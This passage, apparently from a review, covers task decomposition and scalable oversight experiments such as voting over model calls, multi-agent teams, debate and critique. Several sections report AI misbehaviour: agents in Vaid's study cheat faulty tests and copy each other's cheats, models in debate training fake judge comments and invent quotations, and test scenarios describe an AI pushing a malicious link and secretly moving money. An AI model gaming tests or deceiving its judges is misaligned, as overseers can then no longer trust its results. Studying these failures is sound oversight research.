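One of Xu and colleagues' examples will still apply when today's models are obsolete. The task is to find the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker gets 3, 8 and 20, and another gets 5, 9 and 14. The correct answer is 5. If each worker finds the second smallest of its own numbers, the manager receives 8 and 9. Both workers have answered correctly, but no manager could work out 5 from 8 and 9 alone.

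The workers have to answer a different question. If each returns the two smallest numbers in its chunk, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 9 and can pick out the 5. Returning only the smallest number would also work here, but it fails whenever the two smallest numbers in the whole list are in the same chunk. In a shuffled list cut into eight equal chunks, that happens about one time in eight, so a designer who tried the method on a few examples might easily miss the failure.

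Some questions also require longer messages. To find the tenth smallest number overall, each worker has to return its ten smallest. To find the median in a single round, each worker would have to return its whole chunk, so splitting would achieve nothing. The tables in DPOP, the algorithm that chose channels for access points, grow for a similar reason.

Xu and colleagues used a separate model, the planner, to turn the original question into instructions for the workers and the manager. The planner came up with asking for the two smallest numbers by itself, and its instructions worked better than simple hand-written ones on this task and on the multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues count the difference as aggregator error, but it fits their task factor at least as well, since no manager could make up for it.

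The planner didn't always divide the work this well. For a multiple-choice question about what people would wear to a graduation, it told each worker to report on one of the four options without saying which, so several workers could have picked the same option and left another out.

An overseer who checks each worker's answer against the question that worker received will find nothing wrong with 8 and 9, because the mistake is in the questions. Someone has to ask, before looking at any answers, whether correct answers to these questions would be enough to solve the original problem.

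### Success rates for splitting, solving and merging

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, measured each phase separately. They used one model, Llama 3 70B from 2024, for every step. The model solves a problem if it judges it small enough. Otherwise, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each piece, then merges the answers level by level until it has answered the original problem. Turkomatic used the same procedure with crowd workers instead of a single model.

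The main task was to take a list of words and join up, say, the second letter of each. In one version of the experiment, the model had seen examples of splitting and merging from other kinds of problem, but none from this one:

| Words in the list | Splits correct | Pieces solved correctly | Merges correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
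| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Llama never split a list wrongly, and it solved the pieces about equally well however long the original list was, but it got worse at merging the answers as the lists got longer. This is surprising because merging here means writing one string of letters after another, which is about as easy as synthesis can be.

These errors compound, as they would in Ought's deeper trees. If each of eight pieces succeeds 90% of the time and each of seven merges succeeds 81% of the time, the chance of getting everything right is about 10%. Examples of the actual task helped a great deal. With them, 94% of merges and 45% of final answers were correct for the 90-word lists. This fits the crowd-work experiments, in which people also did better with a procedure designed for the job.

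Splitting still did better on long lists than the alternative Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested, which was to ask the model to reason through the whole problem several times and choose the most consistent answer. The two methods used a similar amount of computation. Without task-specific examples, splitting began to do better somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, which was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, it began to do better between five and seven words.

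They also prove a simple condition for splitting to be worthwhile:

P(split correctly) × P(merge correctly) > P(solve directly)

Even if workers solve every piece correctly, the final answer can't be right more often than the split and the merge are both right. If Llama merges correctly 81% of the time but could solve the whole problem directly 85% of the time, improving the workers can't make splitting more accurate than solving the problem directly. For splitting to help, each piece must also be easier than the whole problem.

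The proof assumes that nobody repairs a mistake, but in the experiment Llama sometimes did. In the second task, a piece could use a label to refer to another piece's answer, and when Llama got the label wrong, a worker might receive the instruction "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. At the merging step Llama could detect the error, so it ignored the pieces and solved the original problem itself, which an overseer who needs the tree couldn't do.

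A current model would almost certainly handle 90 words in one go, so splitting would start to help only on longer lists. The condition would be the same, that splitting is more likely to give the right answer than a direct attempt. This is easy to meet for the questions that matter in oversight, because the overseer's chance of solving them directly is close to zero. But meeting the condition doesn't make the answers reliable, since splitting met it on the 90-word lists with 89% of its answers wrong.

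### A million moves without a mistake

Tasks with many steps are hard for a single model even when each step is trivial. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles about rearranging items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves, 34% of those that needed thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than fifty. Across twelve models, letting the model hand exact steps to a program raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

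*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that keeps the language model and makes each call as small as possible. MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Durfee used the same puzzle to show how splitting a problem can reduce the computation a search needs. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks in a single attempt, but almost always failed with more.

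Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with its move and the new position, which go into the next call. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which was small and cheap even in 2025.

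One wrong move in 1,048,575 would have spoiled the result, so MAKER samples several answers for each move and has them vote. It keeps sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is an equally long series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so if each vote is right with probability *p*, it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

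*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

When *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 3, the odds of a correct move are 9³, or 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. That still leaves about 1,400 mistakes over a million moves. Raising *k* to 8 would give about a 98% chance of making no mistakes. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method can handle such long tasks.

Excluding rambling answers, gpt-4.1-mini got about one move in a thousand wrong, and at that rate a lead of three votes is plenty. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers, and the run finished without an error.

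However, the researchers supplied the decomposition. They say they were testing execution, not the ability to work out what to do. With the strategy in the prompt, each step has one correct move, which a few lines of ordinary code could check. Combining the answers is also trivial, because the solution is the list of moves. In a follow-up experiment, the model split multiplication problems itself, though multiplication also has a well-known decomposition. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

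The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In a preliminary test, gpt-4.1-mini attempted 10,000 moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one of them took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the wrong answers for that move mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. The right answer won only because the model made this mistake less than half the time.

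### Moves that come out wrong nearly every time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried one-move calls on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and did not have this luck. The puzzle starts with a row of red checkers on the left, the same number of blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes 195 moves, far fewer than in MAKER, and the prompt again included a strategy.

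The models had no trouble with most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, typically by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. This error doesn't arise with disks, because each disk has its own number.

Voting makes errors on such moves more likely, as it did for the judges who had all read the same misleading quotation. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer has only a 23% chance of being the first to lead by three votes. The system can't recover afterwards, because the next call receives the faulty position with nothing to indicate the error.

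When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% of those with 12 and none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model back some context. It first asks the model for a move several separate times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it has the model play eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before. It throws away any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of the puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 56% of those with 12 and 76% of those with 13.

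This works because the difficulty of a move depends on where the model starts. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, got the hardest move right half the time when its call began at that move, and every time when the call began two moves earlier. So an isolated worker can fail at a step that the same model handles easily as part of a longer stretch of work. That is a problem for designs like Ought's tree, which isolate workers on purpose, because whatever helped GPT-5.2 wasn't in the prompt that the isolated call received.

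Different models made mistakes on largely different moves, which suggests that a panel of different models would have helped. This result is more encouraging than the studies of correlated errors, but models may be less likely to share mistakes in copying a row of checkers than to share mistaken beliefs.

On the puzzles with 13 checkers, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as simple voting. It also relies on disagreement between answers to reveal the hard moves. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's answers were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers from 17 to 70 so that at least one would probably differ. They knew they needed more answers because they had compared the model's answers with the correct ones, but an overseer who sees 17 identical answers without knowing the correct one would have no sign that more are needed.

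Newer models only partly change this picture. GPT-5.2 could solve larger puzzles than o4-mini before getting stuck. On the largest puzzles, it did better when it chose how many moves to make per call than when each call covered one move. But it still got some moves wrong nearly every time.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Puzzles with a known strategy are a narrow test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025; not the Kim who studied correlated errors) compared single AI agents with teams on six kinds of more realistic task. They used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

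There were four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs end to end without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent handed out work and collected the results. In the third, the agents had no leader and debated each other. The fourth had both a leader and some direct contact between members.

| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
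|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9% |
| Routine office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a leader succeeded 63% of the time. In Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and separate agents succeeded 17% of the time. The figures for software and command-line tasks come from only 20 problems each, so small differences there are weak evidence.

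In the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, a single agent made a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third assignment was necessary, because the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used its budget on messages. In financial analysis, a single agent had to search news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had searched widely, while several agents could search different sources at once.

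The simplest team has no synthesis step, so comparing it with the others helps show how much synthesis matters. It did far worse than a single agent at finding information on websites, while teams whose agents either talked to each other or answered to a leader, but not both, did slightly better than one agent. Having a leader made little difference in financial analysis, where the team with a leader scored 63% and the team whose agents talked to each other without one scored 61%. Lesser's group similarly found no clear winner between equals and a hierarchy.

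Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4-fold under a leader. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. By their other measure, which compares how often teams and single agents fail, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. Six kinds of task are too few to be sure, since the tasks that single agents did well may also have been the hardest to split. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting the best arrangement was right in 87% of held-out cases, and the arrangements ranked similarly on newer models that hadn't been used to fit the formula.

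### Cheating that spreads

Contact between agents has a drawback that none of these experiments measured. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the problem. Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

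When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's previous submission, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a teammate cheat, because the team instructions also said that code that passes the tests is accepted. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file, from none to one, and cheating rose from 44% to 96%. The same change raised cheating from 9% to 86% in an older model, gpt-4.1.

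Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents in a team chat worked better, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the file had already marked it as accepted.

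In each network of 256 agents, Vaid planted one that always cheated. Agents could each see the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% after the first round to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

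Whether agents copy cheats depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The set-up also put honest agents at an unusual disadvantage, since no honest solution could pass. Cheating would probably spread more slowly on problems that agents can solve properly.

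This resembles distraction in the early speech programs, which dropped correct phrases of their own to follow up a neighbour's wrong one. In both cases a worker that does well alone does worse after it sees another's result. The speech programs could return to their own work because a wrong phrase soon failed to fit the rest of the recording. But a cheat passes the faulty test, so every further copy looks like another success.

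As a remedy, Lesser's group made its programs more sceptical about whether a neighbour's result was true. That wouldn't stop an agent from copying a cheat, because the code does pass the test. The agent would have to consider whether passing the test was the actual goal. Isolating the agents would prevent the copying, but they would lose the context that helped GPT-5.2 through its hardest moves. Vaid suggests instead that a system should mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would also help.

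## Experiments in which a weaker judge checks a stronger model by parts

Researchers can score a team of language models against known answers, but an overseer has to judge work without knowing the answers. To imitate this, researchers withhold the answers and have people without the relevant knowledge, or a smaller model, judge the work.

As with Ought's trees, a final score can't show whether a poor result came from splitting the problem, judging the pieces or combining the judgements. Only a few of these experiments recorded enough intermediate steps to identify the cause.

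### Books, papers and separate subquestions

In an early attempt to supervise a model this way, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The model summarised passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, until one summary of the whole book was left. People guided the training by writing summaries and by choosing between ones the model wrote. They needed to read only the text that went into each summary, so they could supervise the model without reading the whole book.

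People read 40 whole books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Roughly 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, about the average for a human-written summary, and roughly 15% got a 5. Many summaries read like lists of events, and Wu and colleagues traced part of this incoherence to summarising passages separately. Someone who summarises only chapter 3 can't know, for example, that a letter mentioned there in passing will decide the plot in chapter 30. This fault comes from how the book was split, and a judge who compared each summary only with its own passage could have approved all of them.

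Ought later split questions about scientific papers between calls to a language model. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues describe how a developer searched the record of a run for the step that had gone wrong, then rewrote that step or split it further. This raised accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial from 25% to 65%, and at answering questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%. Such records make it easy to tell a bad split from a bad answer, but the developers knew which runs had failed because they had the correct answers.

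Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested a different benefit in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Their model answered subquestions in separate contexts and then combined the answers. This was usually somewhat less accurate than reasoning through the whole question at once, but the model's conclusions depended more closely on its written reasoning. An overseer needs that link because checking steps that don't affect the conclusion is of little use.

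### Splitting questions between people and a model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026; a different Xu from the one who studied long texts) tests splitting more directly. On a broad set of test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right 50% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-5-mini split each of the questions on which it was least confident into subtasks, about nine on average, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined everything into a final answer.

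| Type of question | Number | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
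| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Overall, splitting did worse than either people or the model alone. Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and could often see why. In one of the deception questions, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link in a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten gardening subtasks, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the split produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini was confident about all 14, so people saw none of them.

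Neither case included a subtask to check whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers to the subtasks wouldn't have helped. GPT-5-mini had detected most of the deception when it judged the questions whole. It left out this check unintentionally when it split them, but a deceptive model could leave it out on purpose.

GPT-5-mini failed differently on the science questions. On some, it was at least 90% confident in every subtask answer and still reached the wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues blame mistakes in those answers, which the final step could not catch. On some logic puzzles, the subtasks covered translating each character's statement into formal logic but not solving the puzzle, which left all the difficulty to synthesis.

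Some of the gains are also less impressive than they look. GPT-5-mini gave people almost none of the subtasks about long stories, so the 63% there is essentially its own score. The 18% on expert questions is two out of eleven. The best evidence for splitting comes from the questions about facts, which often need several independent pieces of information that a person can look up. Even there, the split method got only two more questions right than people alone.

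Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, on questions it answered incorrectly. Most people adopted one of the suggestions even when the model's own answer was wrong. Judges who see a worker's proposed answer to a leaf question may therefore be least useful when the worker is mistaken.

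### What the debate trials compared

In debate, an opponent can bring up whatever the stronger model leaves out, so the model doesn't have sole control over what the judge considers. In the first trials, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who had read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and takes questions from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' mistakes in these consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

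Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the set-up in 2024 with language models as debaters. Compared with giving judges only the question, debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. But the judges couldn't see the text, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that when debaters had no more information than the judges, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

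Doing better than consultancy is also a low bar. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, observe that it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who believes everything a mostly honest model says will usually be right but provides no oversight.

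Their alternative measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 when a model argues for that instead. The model's advantage from honesty is then

log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

A negative number would mean that a model does better by lying than by being honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this kind of measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In some runs, the models being judged had calculators. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy gave honesty a smaller advantage than having the judge ignore the model altogether, apparently because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was small, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to.

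These trials tested little of the splitting that debate's theory relies on, because the judge typically read the whole exchange and answered the original question instead of ruling on one small claim. Their successes and failures are therefore weak evidence of how well a tree of claims would work. Prover-estimator debate, which splits claims repeatedly, seems to have had no trial. The review of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the theoretical work and mentions no experiment on it.

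### When a critic's opinion is worth having

The trial by Elasky and colleagues helps explain why debate sometimes makes no difference. One copy of a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with a judge that heard only the solver's defence. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and looked at whether the judges had checked anything themselves.

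| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

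The changes for the last two pairs could be due to chance. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The checking rates come from a sample of the correct verdicts.

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so its critiques added nothing useful. These judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, five pairs aren't enough to show whether either problem alone would prevent a benefit.

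Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. Matching the critic this closely is reassuring only if the critic is honest. All the critics here could choose which side to take, and nobody told them to mislead. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, the collaborative method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed account than to choose between two skilled opponents. But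 the agreed account will include any mistake both models make and conceal anything both want to hide.

### Judges who start out wrong

People often come to a debate with an opinion. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and the person then chose between the statements.

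People who judged a debate alone improved from 41% correct to 58%, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51% to 49%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but it may be partly due to that group happening to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Only about 90 people judged alone in this way, too few to be confident that their final 58% was better than guessing.

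Majority votes did better, rising from 43% to 63% after the debate, and to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering again made no difference. Combining the judgements by a simple rule worked at least as well as combining them through conversation.

Results were less consistent for model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. All three small open-weight models got worse, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72% to 48%. If this pattern is general, debate helps least when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for.

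In another part of the experiment, panels of models with conflicting beliefs discussed the debate. When all seven members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. So discussion spread mistakes among copies of one model but corrected them in mixed panels.

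Half of Claude's arguments in this study supported a falsehood, so the judges faced arguments meant to mislead them. The accuracy figures don't show whether the judges erred because a debater failed to raise the decisive point or because they misjudged it.

### Training against a weak judge

Debate is meant for training, which gives a model many chances to discover what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with competition-style mathematics. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to convince a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critique in the other. The same model wrote the critique in a second role and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

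Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge approved more and more solutions as their accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It then stayed near that peak. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because an overseer without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

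The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the stronger one.

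Kenton and colleagues also told some models to mislead. A solver told to give wrong answers did so at first, but soon went back to solving the problems because right answers were easier to defend. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them, but the solver's accuracy still improved. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired its own reasons to deceive might not stop as easily as the solver, which had only been instructed to give wrong answers.

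In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the truth. So the critic could work out the information the judge needed, but had difficulty getting the judge to accept it. This suggests that the problem was poor judgement rather than how the problem was split.

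When solutions were split into short numbered steps without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format made the problems harder to solve. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even with a critic, finding a flaw in one step didn't settle this, because a flawed argument can reach a correct answer, and the judge might then have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

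### Judging critiques instead of answers

Another way to make the judge's task smaller is to have them assess somebody else's assessment. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, first tried this with 32 graduates answering exam questions. Two people answered a question, two more each compared the answers and wrote a critique, and a fifth read everything and gave a final answer. Since this takes five people's work, the fair comparison is with a majority vote of five separate attempts:

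| Exam | One attempt | Majority of five attempts | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 61% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 80% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% |

Much of the improvement comes from using more people. Each exam had 64 questions, so the remaining advantage of critiques is one to six questions per exam.

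Wen and colleagues then had people judge the answers and critiques of Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. People working alone scored 44% on mathematics, and the largest Qwen model scored 63%. People who compared two of its answers scored 69%, those who compared two of its critiques scored 70%, and those who judged one level higher scored 66%. Accuracy fell at the highest level in three of the four combinations of exam and model, so there is little sign that judging keeps getting easier at higher levels.

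The selection of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, which are those where an overseer most needs help. In a separate test with models as judges, a Qwen model given two wrong answers found the right one only about 1% of the time. None of the critics in these experiments was trying to mislead, and each judge saw all the earlier work. The study therefore shows that honest critiques can direct a judge's attention, which is easier than judging isolated pieces.

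### Specialists who can only rule things out

A question may also be too broad for any one expert to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) splits the judging by field of expertise. Suppose a medical question has four possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis in that person's field is correct. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

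These answers are enough to estimate how often a model is right. When the model is right, it never picks an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, there are three wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out the one it picked is one in three. With *K* options, if the model avoids the ruled-out option a fraction *q* of the time, its estimated accuracy is

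(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

A model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time on four-option questions therefore has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer, so at 70% accuracy an equally precise estimate needs nearly four times as many of these judgements, according to Yin and colleagues' formula.

Synthesis here is arithmetic, and the specialists don't need to see the model's answer, so it can't sway them. But the arithmetic magnifies their mistakes. If 5% of the options they rule out are correct, a perfect model will appear to be right only 85% of the time. The method also gives an average over many questions, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer. And it requires a list of options that includes the right one, which research reports and proposed plans don't have.

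### Leaf questions about research

Most of these experiments used questions with definite answers. Overseers of AI research would also have to make judgements such as which of two proposed experiments is more promising, and splitting a research plan into parts may well produce leaf questions of this kind. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone choosing at random would match at least 60% of the experts' choices about one time in 25, so the result is only weak evidence that even the best model can judge proposals.

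Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored close to chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Each pair requires only one judgement, so neither a bad split nor bad synthesis can explain these results. The experts' labels are opinions about which research is worth doing, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. But an overseer who used these models to judge such leaf questions would have no good way to tell when the model was right.

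## Observation of systems in use

Companies already use teams of AI agents for mathematics, software and research. Accounts of this work lack the controls of an experiment, but they cover far larger jobs than most experiments could. An overseer can rely more on the results when something can check the combined answer. A program can do this in mathematics, but most other work has no equivalent.

### Proofs that a program can check

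Mathematicians split long proofs into lemmas, which are smaller statements with their own proofs. For example, to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*, one person can prove the lemma that it is always even while another separately proves the lemma that it is always divisible by 3. Somebody then has to combine the lemmas by proving that any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. This last step, the synthesis, needs care because the same reasoning fails for 4 and 6, since 12 is divisible by both but not by their product, 24.

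Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks every step, including the one that combines the lemmas. A mathematician can also state the two lemmas, mark their proofs as missing, and have Lean confirm that the theorem would follow from them. Other people can then fill in the proofs. The judge in the tutoring example had to estimate whether three true subclaims established the conclusion, whereas Lean rejects a proof whose lemmas don't establish the theorem.

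Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. The open project unsorry is listed on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. According to its description, formal mathematics is the one domain "where you don't have to trust the worker". The project's founder, who isn't a developer, had an AI model build the first version in seven hours in June 2026. Less than two weeks later, the project had 2,349 verified proofs.

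### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

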